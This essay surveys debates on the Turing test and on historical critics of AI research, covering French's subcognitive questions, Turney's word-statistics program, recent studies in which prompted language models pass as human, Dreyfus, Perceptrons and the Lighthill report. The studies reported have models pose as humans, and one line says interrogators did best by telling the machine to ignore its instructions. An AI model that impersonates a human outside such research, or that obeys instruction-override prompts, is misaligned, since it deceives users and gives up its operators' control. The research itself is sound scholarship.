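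An opponent might protest that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, so French also proposed a game in which the players rate invented words from 0 to 10. How plausible is "Flugblogs" as the name of a new Kellogg's breakfast cereal? As the name of a computer company? As a name for big air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water? How good is "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, as the surname of an accountant in a W. C. Fields film, or as the surname of a glamorous film star? The interrogator would ask fifty to a hundred of these. French thought "Flugblogs" an awful name for a cereal because "flug" stirs up "thug", "ugly" and "ugh", while "blogs" stirs up "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it also calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", and because the "ugly" in it brings the Ugly Duckling to mind. No dictionary contains the words, so a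 machine cannot look them up. (Most people would now hear something else in "Flugblogs". The interrogator's poll has to be recent.)

The game also works with everyday words, as in the seemingly innocent "Rate dry leaves as hiding places." No definition of dry leaves says that children hide in piles of them. French would have given them about a 4. He concluded that the test could not exclude subcognitive questions to help the machine, because no clear line separates them from the questions about categories and analogies that any decent test of intelligence has to include. Even Turing's imaginary examiner asked one when he suggested "a winter's day" for the sonnet.

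French was criticizing the test. He imagined an island whose only flying animals are seagulls, where two philosophers decide that a machine can fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats would fail. He thought the Turing test similarly detects human intelligence but is of little use for detecting intelligence in general.

French was more confident ten years later. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he wrote that the chances of any machine passing were "virtually non-existent", and he added questions about the body. For example, if you press your palms together, fold down the two middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and then try to part the other pairs of fingertips one at a time, the ring fingers will not separate. A person can find this out in seconds, but a machine without hands would need a theory of how hand muscles work.

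### Turney's search engine

Step 5 is the weak point of the argument, and Peter Turney, a computer scientist at Canada's National Research Council, challenged it in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001). He agreed with French that the test was too closely tied to human beings, but he thought a computer could pick up the associations from text, because people leave traces of them in what they write.

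His program measured how strongly two words go together by a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

score = log₂ [ p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B)) ]

Here p(A) is the probability that word A occurs in a document, and p(A and B) is the probability that both words occur. If the words occur independently, p(A and B) equals p(A) × p(B), so the fraction is 1 and the score is 0. The score rises as they appear together more often than they would by chance. To compare several Bs with the same A, one can drop the logarithm and p(A), because neither affects the order. This leaves p(A and B) / p(B), the probability that a document containing B also contains A.

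Turney estimated the probabilities by counting results from AltaVista, a search engine that then covered about 350 million web pages. "Flugly" was too rare to search for, so he used "Flu\*", which matched any word that began with those letters and had up to five more. For the actress, he calculated the fraction of pages containing both "actress" and "glamorous" that also had a "Flu\*" word within ten words of "actress". He did the same for the accountant and the bear, replacing "glamorous" with "movie" and "teddy" respectively. He then rescaled the three fractions so that the lowest became 1 and the highest became 10.

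| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a match / all pages | Probability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous Hollywood actress | 1 / 12,216 | 0.000082 | 1 |
| An accountant in a W. C. Fields film | 4 / 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| A child's teddy bear | 421 / 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |

The accountant's rating, for example, is 1 + 9 × (0.00018 − 0.000082) / (0.00083 − 0.000082), which rounds to 2. The resulting order matches the one French had given. Turney had fixed the method beforehand and allowed himself only one try.

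This is thin evidence. The scale guarantees a 1 and a 10 whatever the counts are, and three items in random order would match French's order one time in six. The only match for the actress was a page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, where "Fluid" happened to appear near "actress". French had also called "Flugly" a good name for the accountant, but the program rated it only 2. It gave the smells of wet bath towels and hospital corridors a neutral 5 because it found no relevant pages for either. Turney checked the answers only with an informal survey. He acknowledged most of these weaknesses, and said he wanted only to show that a machine without a body could give human-like answers. He also suggested that there is "a lot of subcognitive knowledge latent in human writing", which turned out to matter much more than his program.

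### French and Labiouse's rejoinder

In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) ran Turney's method on questions of their own. They asked 26 American undergraduates to rate lawyers as various things, and the students found lawyers most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program gave "lawyers as slimeballs" its lowest rating, 1.06, just below "lawyers as kangaroos" at 1.17. It also rated ten men's and ten women's names as names for a father and then for a mother. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of +0.99, and "John" was rated the best name for either parent. Its ratings of names for Israeli and Palestinian ministers were correlated almost as closely, at +0.98.

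They also explained the failures. Writers who want to avoid repeating "blunder" use "mistake" or "slip" instead, so synonyms often appear close together, and a program that counts neighbouring words does well on vocabulary tests. But "father" is also usually close to "mother", and the counts don't show how the two differ. Some related ideas rarely appear together in writing. Few people have written about banana splits as medicine, but anyone whose mother bought them ice cream after they had their tonsils out can see the connection.

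These were fair criticisms of Turney's program, but French and Labiouse then made two larger claims. The first was a hedged forecast that getting from word statistics to human-like answers would be difficult and "most likely" impossible. The second was that an interrogator could try out her questions in advance on programs like Turney's and keep only those the programs got wrong. The machine would escape detection only if no questions were left. That makes French's position very hard to refute, because a machine could answer nearly everything as a person would and still lose to an interrogator who had searched for the exceptions.

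### Language models take the test

Language models also learn from which words people use together, but by predicting each word from everything before it rather than by counting neighbours. They did not pass the Turing test at once. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues had judges question GPT-3.5, one of the models behind the early ChatGPT, and a person side by side in live conversations, and the judges told them apart every time. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players who chatted with a model recognised it in only 60% of games. That is under Turing's 70%, but two minutes is short and the players had nobody to compare the model with.

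Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the version that most people regard as standard. They released their first results in March 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and PNAS published an extended study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026. Interrogators used a split screen to message a person and a machine for five minutes, then had to say which was the human. The 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants each took four turns as interrogator and four as the human witness, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

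Some of the models received only a short prompt. It told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human, and it gave background such as recent news. Others were also told to play a persona: a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. Later they ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

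| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was chosen as the human significantly more often than the real people it was up against, both among students and online. Online participants chose LLaMa 65% of the time but students only 45%, perhaps because students could ask each other about campus life. Hayes and Ford's worry about establishing that there is no difference applies here, since interrogators who were not trying would also have been right half the time. But the same interrogators easily identified ELIZA, the control, as a machine, so they must have been paying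 some attention.

Turing's forecast has therefore come true, about 25 years late and with far larger machines than he had in mind. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion connection strengths, each stored in several binary digits. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fulfilled the forecast, because interrogators identified the human in only 62% to 64% of their games. GPT-4o did not, because they did so in 79% of its games. ELIZA is some sixty years old and understands nothing, but it missed the forecast's threshold by only seven percentage points.

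The persona made a large difference, and a sceptic could argue that it excused weak answers, as Eugene Goostman's did. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that tricks of style can explain why a machine fails but not why it beats half of the real people. Their reply is only partly persuasive, because an introverted 19-year-old who types in slang can also get away with short, vague answers, though less so than a child who barely speaks the language. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out how to do so.

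A more recent test suggests that language models can now pass a Turing test in Finnish with no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to a language model and asked it to write the prompt. ChatGPT 5.2 then played 36 games, which lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that it would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

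With so few games, the judges' long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The model was also given the length of the human's answer and had to match it, which removed one possible clue. The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. They show that the judges expected the model to be weak at colloquial Finnish, which it no longer was. In 23 exchanges they took it as a sign of a human, and they were right in only two.

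### Would French's interrogator have done better?

French might object that none of these people were the interrogator he described. They had not polled anyone, and the most common tactic in the American games was small talk, used in 61% of them. His claim was about a rigorously administered test. Jones and Bergen themselves say that experts in AI or psychology might still tell people from machines. No published test of a current model seems to have followed French's full procedure, so we can only estimate how a model would do on each part.

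If he was right about why machines fail, questions about living in a body should have been unusually good at exposing them, even when amateurs asked them. But in the American games, questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. In the Finnish games, judges did no better than chance in the 14 exchanges that centered on physical or sensory experience. An earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen mention, fits his explanation better, because the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Interrogators in the American games did best when they typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions, neither of which has to do with having a body.

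The most relevant evidence on the polling itself comes from studies that compare models' associations with people's, and it is mixed. Kello and Bruna, in *Emergent Mental Lexicon Functions in ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT to rate 390 words on various scales and found moderate to high correlations with average human ratings, higher for GPT-4 than for its predecessor. This task is close to French's rating game, and Turney's program would have done far worse at it. But an article in the Sun Journal describes a test closer to "rate dry leaves as hiding places", in which people and models judged how much sense pairs of words make. The models rated some meaningless pairs as more meaningful than 95% of people did. Even the best models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, performed well below people, though both are now a few generations old.

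Free associations also differ. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, gave people and language models emotionally loaded words and collected their associations. The two sets overlapped only moderately, and the models' associations were more predictable and exaggerated the emotion. Zhang and colleagues showed judges single word associations from people and from several older models, and the judges did barely better than guessing. A simple statistical classifier trained on examples did far better with the same words. French would have expected there to be a difference that an interrogator with the right tools could find.

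Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with GPT-5 in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. A program using only simple features of the text could tell GPT-5's answers from people's 92.5% of the time. Human judges were only a little better than chance, while GPT-5 was very good at the same task. So a machine's answers can differ detectably from people's even when human judges miss the difference. But the features that distinguished GPT-5's answers included punctuation and a lack of typing errors, which have little to do with having had a human childhood, and a different prompt might remove them.

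French's rule for choosing between the players has a flaw as well. He assumed that the human would be the one closer to the average answers. Suppose that people's ratings on a typical question have a standard deviation of σ, and that a machine's ratings are off the human average by b and vary by s. The expected squared distance from the average is σ² for the person and b² + s² for the machine. Over a long list of questions, the machine will therefore look more human whenever

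b² + s² < σ²

If people typically differ from the average by 2 points out of 10, a machine that is always 1 point off wins easily. It can win without human associations as long as its errors are smaller than the ordinary differences between people. Turney's program could not keep its errors that small with fathers and mothers, but a model whose ratings closely follow human averages might. The interrogator could respond by looking for the player whose answers are suspiciously typical, and Vintar and Javoršek's results suggest that this would be a good idea. It would be a different test from French's, though, and it would catch the machine for being too close to the human average.

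A well-prepared expert with statistical tools could quite likely still identify a current model as a machine in a long enough session. French predicted this but gave the wrong reason. He thought only living a human life could supply the associations, but models such as LLaMa-3.1-405B, which had never processed a picture, have learned a large share of them from text, as Turney expected.

French was right, in his 1990 seagull analogy, that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine is. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and one of the better reasons for deciding that a witness was human was that it did not know something. Some people picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Bergen now also says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

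### Block's objection

French and Turing agreed that a machine which passed would be intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block had already denied this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within the length of the test. When the judge types something, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins that way and replies with its next line. When the judge answers, it searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its replies would always be sensible, but all it does is look things up. Any intelligence in the conversation came from the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside to produce it, so no test of behaviour alone can settle the matter. (John Searle's Chinese room, from the year before, is a related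 argument about understanding.)

Block's machine would be impractical to build. In one of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, the typical conversation had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the judge. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, the machine's list would have to cover 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, different series of questions. LLaMa, by comparison, has about 4 × 10¹¹ connection strengths. Block knew that his machine was impractical and did not think it mattered, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence simply *is* the ability to converse sensibly, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

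Block's objection does matter for what people should conclude from a real pass. Language models can't be Block's machine, so they must produce most of their replies by some more efficient method, and it is reasonable to ask whether that method is intelligent. Segersven and Henttonen think that objections like Block's underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation requires. But the American results give Block's conclusion some separate support. GPT-4.5 failed without a persona and passed when given the persona of a shy young person, which can hardly have made it more intelligent.

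| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Turing (1950): by about 2000, interrogators will be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | Refuted for 2000; true by 2025 |
| Block (1981): passing would not prove intelligence | Upheld as a point of logic; he made no forecast |
| French (1990, 2000): no machine without a human life could pass | Refuted for ordinary interrogators; undecided for one who polls people first |
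| French (1990): the test detects human-like intelligence, not intelligence in general | Upheld |
| Hayes and Ford (1995): passing is not a sensible goal for AI | Upheld; whether the goal did harm is undecided |
| Turney (2001): a computer without a body can give human-like answers to subcognitive questions | Upheld for many questions, though his own program was poor evidence |
| French and Labiouse (2001): word statistics will most likely never be enough | Mixed: right about counting neighbours, too pessimistic about learning from text |
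| Critics of the 2014 announcement: Eugene Goostman did not pass | Upheld |

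## Were the critics who called whole approaches to AI dead ends right?

French expected machines to fail one particular test, but other critics made broader claims. Between 1965 and 1973, a philosopher, two AI researchers and an applied mathematician each judged that an established line of AI research had little further to go. Those judgments can now be checked against half a century of later research.

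### Simon's forecasts and Dreyfus's reply

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He made four predictions for the next ten years, which he published with his colleague Allen Newell:

- A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
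- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

All four predictions are rated "refuted" because none had come true by 1967. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion thirty years after that deadline. Computers have also since proved important theorems, but most psychological theories still don't take the form of programs.

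The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI work through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there (Brey, 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the field to alchemy and checked its published claims against what the programs had done. One reviewer had praised a geometry program for a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed, but Pappus had given the same proof, that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, around AD 300. Newell and Simon's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and a leading researcher now called the outlook "grim". In every area, Dreyfus saw quick success on the easy cases, followed by large promises and then a stall.

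He thought the stall had a cause. People, he argued, process information in at least three ways that programs do not.

People use things at the edge of their attention. A chess player thinking aloud for Newell and Simon began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then worked through possible moves. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus thought that was too few for the player to have found the undefended piece by checking. He concluded that a vague awareness of the whole board had drawn the player's eye to it.

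People also see what is essential in a problem. Newell and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by ignoring inessential steps. But before the program ran, they had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part of the work that took insight.

Finally, people put up with ambiguity and reduce it only as far as they need to. Dreyfus borrowed his best example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. In it, Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, because it would need to know a practically infinite number of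 facts. Dreyfus added that a program could never search through them all in time.

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said how far digital computers could get in each.

| Area | Some of his examples | What he expected | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Nonsense syllables, word-for-word dictionaries | Success | Success |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers | Success | Success |
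| Complex formal | Chess, go | Only a little progress | Programs beat the best players, from 1997 at chess and from 2016 at go |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translation, distorted patterns | Nothing | Neural networks on digital computers do all of these |

### Where Dreyfus overreached

Dreyfus's verdict on the programs of his day has been upheld. Programmers never managed to cover ordinary language with explicit rules, and they got stuck on context and common knowledge, as he had predicted. Armstrong and colleagues call his work "very prescient".

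His criticism went beyond those programs. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that further optimism bordered on self-delusion, and that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines until there were "non-digital automata". He expanded the critique into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

His paper contains two arguments for a limit. The weaker one concerns how computers process information, where he conceded that there was "no way to fix a limit" to how closely clever programs might approximate what people do. He therefore based his claim of a limit in principle on the other argument, which concerns the information itself. A digital computer, he said, can deal only with separate, explicit facts, but in everyday life there is no end to the facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse may need to know that it is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey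 has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine would either never finish checking such possibilities or leave some out and sometimes do worse than an intelligent human.

A digital computer does not have to run programs that consult explicit facts one after another. Dreyfus quoted Shannon's hope for a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities, and whose individual components did not have simple, easily described functions. Dreyfus assumed this would take a new kind of hardware. A neural network fits Shannon's description fairly well, since it is usually hard to say what any one connection is for, and engineers run neural networks as programs on digital machines. Nobody gives such a network a list of facts about pens and toy boxes. It learns about their sizes from text, and what it learns is spread across many connections. Language models now routinely handle sentences like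 Bar-Hillel's.

Dreyfus's verdict against digital computers therefore counts as "refuted". He came to see how much the method mattered. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother contrasted symbolic AI, which modeled intelligence on problem solving, with neural networks, which modeled it on learning.

### Papert's "budget of fallacies"

AI researchers mostly treated Dreyfus as a nuisance. The longest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus also taught. Papert (1968) wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that a taxi driver or his own maiden aunt Agatha held the same opinions and expressed them just as well.

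Much of the memo is abuse, but several of the objections are good. Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology published in 1963, so he was describing the earliest programs. He had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". About two years later, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and he lost badly. When a newsletter printed the game above his words, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. That defense fits the sentence but is harder to apply to the whole paper, which put chess among the things that digital computers could do only to a small extent.

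Papert also checked Dreyfus's arithmetic. Dreyfus had explained the success of checkers programs by saying that they could explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead. With about seven legal moves in each position, there would be 7²⁰ sequences, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁶. A computer that examined a million of them per second would need some 2,500 years to choose one move. Checkers programs must therefore have used a cleverer method than exhaustive search, and the difference Dreyfus saw between checkers and chess was one of degree.

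According to Papert, the horse-racing argument sets a superhuman standard for computers. People leave out relevant facts too, and sometimes lose to better-informed people or to machines. Saying that a computer will *sometimes* do worse than an intelligent human therefore tells us very little.

Papert's most important objection to Dreyfus was about size. Even if the machines of the 1950s had failed because the tasks were beyond them, Papert wrote, one could still ask whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better, and Dreyfus had never asked. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Hardly anyone on either side was asking about size, but it was the right question, because today's neural networks depend on an increase in computing power far larger than a millionfold.

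But Papert was dismissive too. "There is no stagnation", he wrote, in a memo dated two months after the deadline for Simon's forecasts had passed. He argued that outsiders mistake maturity for stagnation because a mature field works on technical problems instead of building whole thinking machines. Outsiders can make that mistake, but researchers in a field that really had stalled could give the same explanation. By his own account, Papert also examined chess and checkers in more detail than they deserved, because Dreyfus had devoted so much space to them. These games were the weakest part of Dreyfus's case and language was the strongest, and researchers would have done well to listen to him on language. Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus's paper could have changed AI research for the better if it had been less antagonistic.

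Papert thought the "Dreyfusians" were as extreme as the romantics who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. By then he was well into writing a book about such machines.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The machine in question was the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The US Navy paid for it and announced it to the press in 1958. One Oklahoma newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, set out to discover what such machines could and could not do. (Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, had been at school with Rosenblatt.)

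A perceptron makes decisions by weighing evidence. In the simplest case it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

Learning means adjusting the weights and the threshold. Rosenblatt's group had proved that if any setting gives the right answers, a simple training procedure will eventually find one.

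For some tasks there is no such setting. The best-known is exclusive-or, which means answering "yes" when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The four possible cases require:

1. Inputs 0 and 0, answer "no": 0 ≤ θ
2. Inputs 1 and 0, answer "yes": w₁ > θ
3. Inputs 0 and 1, answer "yes": w₂ > θ
4. Inputs 1 and 1, answer "no": w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth inequality, so no amount of training can find weights that satisfy all four.

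A second layer removes the difficulty. Two intermediate units receive the inputs. Unit A fires if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means at least one input is 1. Unit B fires if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means both inputs are 1. The output unit outputs "yes" if A − B > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
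| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The perceptrons Minsky and Papert studied were more powerful than the two-input one. They could add up the results of many small tests on an image, as long as each test was fixed in advance. A single test that used both inputs could compute exclusive-or, so the interesting theorems assume a limit on how much of the image each test can use. Minsky and Papert proved, for example, that if every test is confined to a small area, no perceptron can determine whether a drawing is all in one piece.

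The proof uses the exclusive-or argument on a larger scale. Take a long figure that is in separate pieces and whose left and right ends can each be redrawn. Redrawing either end alone connects the pieces, but redrawing both leaves the figure in pieces again. No single test can cover both ends, so redrawing the left end changes the total by a, and redrawing the right end changes it by b, whatever the other end looks like. If the original total is S, classifying the first three figures correctly requires S ≤ θ, S + a > θ and S + b > θ. The first two inequalities make a positive, so S + a + b is larger than S + b and must also exceed θ. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the figure with both ends redrawn as connected.

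These theorems score "upheld" because they are proven for every perceptron of the kind described, no matter how many tests it adds up or how long it trains.

### What they guessed

Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert discussed networks with more layers, about which they had proved little. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these networks, and called it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, meaning a proof that training succeeds. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reproduces the passage.

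By 1969 researchers knew that layered networks could compute exclusive-or, but nobody had a good way to train them. When a network with one layer of adjustable weights gives a wrong answer, it is clear which way to move each weight. With two layers, the error may come from any of the intermediate units. If those units have sharp thresholds, small adjustments don't show which one is at fault, because a slight change to one of a unit's weights usually changes nothing.

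The method that eventually worked, backpropagation, became widely known in 1986. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the error E. Suppose that w is a weight leading into an intermediate unit, h is that unit's output, and v is the weight that carries h on to the total z in the output unit. The chain rule of calculus then gives w its share of the blame:

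∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂z × v × ∂h/∂w

Training repeatedly moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces E. The same calculation extends backwards through any number of layers. Developers train language models this way, with dozens of layers or more.

The "sterile" judgement therefore scores "refuted", about as clearly as any judgement can. Minsky and Papert were right that the guarantee did not carry over. Backpropagation may settle on weights that are not the best, and no general theorem shows that it will succeed, but engineers have managed without one.

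Minsky and Papert make a related mistake in the introduction to *Perceptrons*. They report that experiments with perceptrons had been disappointing, and that a larger system or more running time usually didn't improve the results much. That may well have been true in the 1960s, but only a year earlier Papert had criticized Dreyfus for drawing general conclusions from puny machines.

O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls Minsky and Papert's judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It might be a candidate for that description because of its consequences, but it was mildly worded. Minsky and Papert labelled it as intuition and invited others to overturn it. It therefore hardly fits the definition of a confident dismissal used for these cases, although the people who repeated it were confident.

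### How the question came to be treated as closed

Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general had failed. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading did not follow from the mathematics, and that it became the official history because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach, with its own authorities and ways of distributing money. When interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the history.

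The interviews and documents in Olazaran's earlier thesis give this some support. Minsky told him that network researchers had been "trying to get money to build bigger machines" that didn't seem to be leading to progress, and that he and Papert had then worked out the theory of what such machines could do. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he had worried the networks were wasting funds. Papert's 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* retells the affair as Snow White. An artificial sister, jealous of the natural one, wants the money of Lord DARPA, who stands for the US defence research agency, and sends Minsky and Papert as huntsmen to kill her sister.

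David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and the cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye, though only one is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so a machine with human weaknesses suited his purpose. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. Bernard Widrow, who built networks at Stanford, thought they had defined the perceptron narrowly enough to prove it could do nothing, and that his own group had already gone well beyond it.

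Olazaran goes further than this evidence requires in holding that one side's technical superiority is always a result of how a scientific controversy ends, and so can't explain why it ended. That can't be right for exclusive-or, because no shift in funding or prestige would have let a one-layer perceptron compute it. His account works much better for the step from one layer to many, where there was no proof and people had to decide whom to believe. Even there, the network researchers had a technical problem. They could not train the machines they were recommending, and Block himself conceded that no existing perceptron could "even begin to compete with a mouse". A funder in 1969 could reasonably have preferred symbolic AI, but giving the alternative almost nothing would have been harder to justify.

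### Lighthill and the explosion of combinations

Symbolic AI soon faced a similar judgement. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess the field, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of two of them, automation for particular industrial purposes and computer models that helped scientists study the brain. He thought the third, which was meant to connect the other two and included general-purpose robots and problem solvers, had failed to deliver what its advocates promised.

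Lighthill's main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. When a program looks for a solution by trying sequences of steps, the number of sequences multiplies as the problem grows. With Papert's figure of about 30 legal moves in a chess position, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means trying 729 million sequences (30⁶), and every further move multiplies this by 30. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones. Lighthill thought programs avoided this only where people had built in a great deal of knowledge about the particular task, which left little hope for general methods.

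The Research Council cut back its support, and for the next decade British AI survived mainly at a few universities. The report was probably not the only cause, since the largest group, at Edinburgh, had already been weakened by quarrels among its leaders. The government resumed substantial funding in 1983, when Britain was worried about a Japanese programme to build a new generation of computers.

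McCarthy objected in a review that Lighthill's three parts had no place for what AI researchers considered their main business, which was to study how problems can be solved, whether by brains or machines and whatever the application. He also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. This was true, and much of their work tried to limit it, but that didn't mean they had solved it. McCarthy admitted that too many papers merely reported that a computer had done something for the first time, without explaining what anyone had learned from it.

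Later programs got round the explosion by searching much less. If a chess program considers only three promising moves at each step, looking six moves ahead means 3⁶, or 729, sequences, a million times fewer than before. The hard part is choosing the three moves. Greenblatt's program used rules to pick plausible moves. Deep Blue combined rules for judging positions with enormous speed. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best go players in 2016, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it searched only a tiny part of the possibilities. This looks a good deal like the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus described in chess players and thought no digital computer could do. A successor, AlphaZero, used one method to learn chess, go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules.

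Lighthill's verdict scores "upheld" as a description of the general problem solvers of 1973. The number of possibilities that an exhaustive search must check still grows as fast as it did then. But if the verdict is read as a claim that general methods could not overcome this explosion without human knowledge of each task, it scores "refuted", at least for games, where the rules are exact and a program can practise any number of times.

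### From one method to every method

Critics can be right about future programs as well as existing ones. The exclusive-or theorem, for example, covers every one-layer perceptron that anyone will ever build. It has lasted because Minsky and Papert said exactly which machines they meant, and their proof used only the features that define those machines.

Dreyfus and Lighthill each had evidence against one method but drew conclusions about anything that might replace it. Dreyfus made a claim about digital computers in general, but his argument was about programs that handle explicit facts, and digital computers can run other kinds of program. Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion applied to programs that search without much guidance, and he did not foresee that a program might learn where to look.

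Papert's memo helps explain the mistake by distinguishing four barriers to progress: things that no finite machine can do, things that nobody yet knows how to do, things that cost too much, and a shortage of talented people. He was right to accuse Dreyfus of seeing a barrier of the first kind where the others were more likely. Nobody yet knew how to train a layered network well either, and computers were too small to take full advantage of a good method. These barriers are hard to tell apart from inside a stalled project, because whichever one is responsible, the program doesn't work.

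When funders believe that an approach is a dead end, fewer people work on it, and the lack of results can then seem to confirm the verdict. Someone scoring the verdict "sterile" in 1980 might well have marked it "upheld", but that would have been a poor test because so few people had been trying to prove it wrong.

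## Has it been settled whether a machine's symbols can mean anything?

Dreyfus and Lighthill argued about what programs would be able to do. The philosopher John Searle was willing to assume that a program could answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, but denied it would understand a word.

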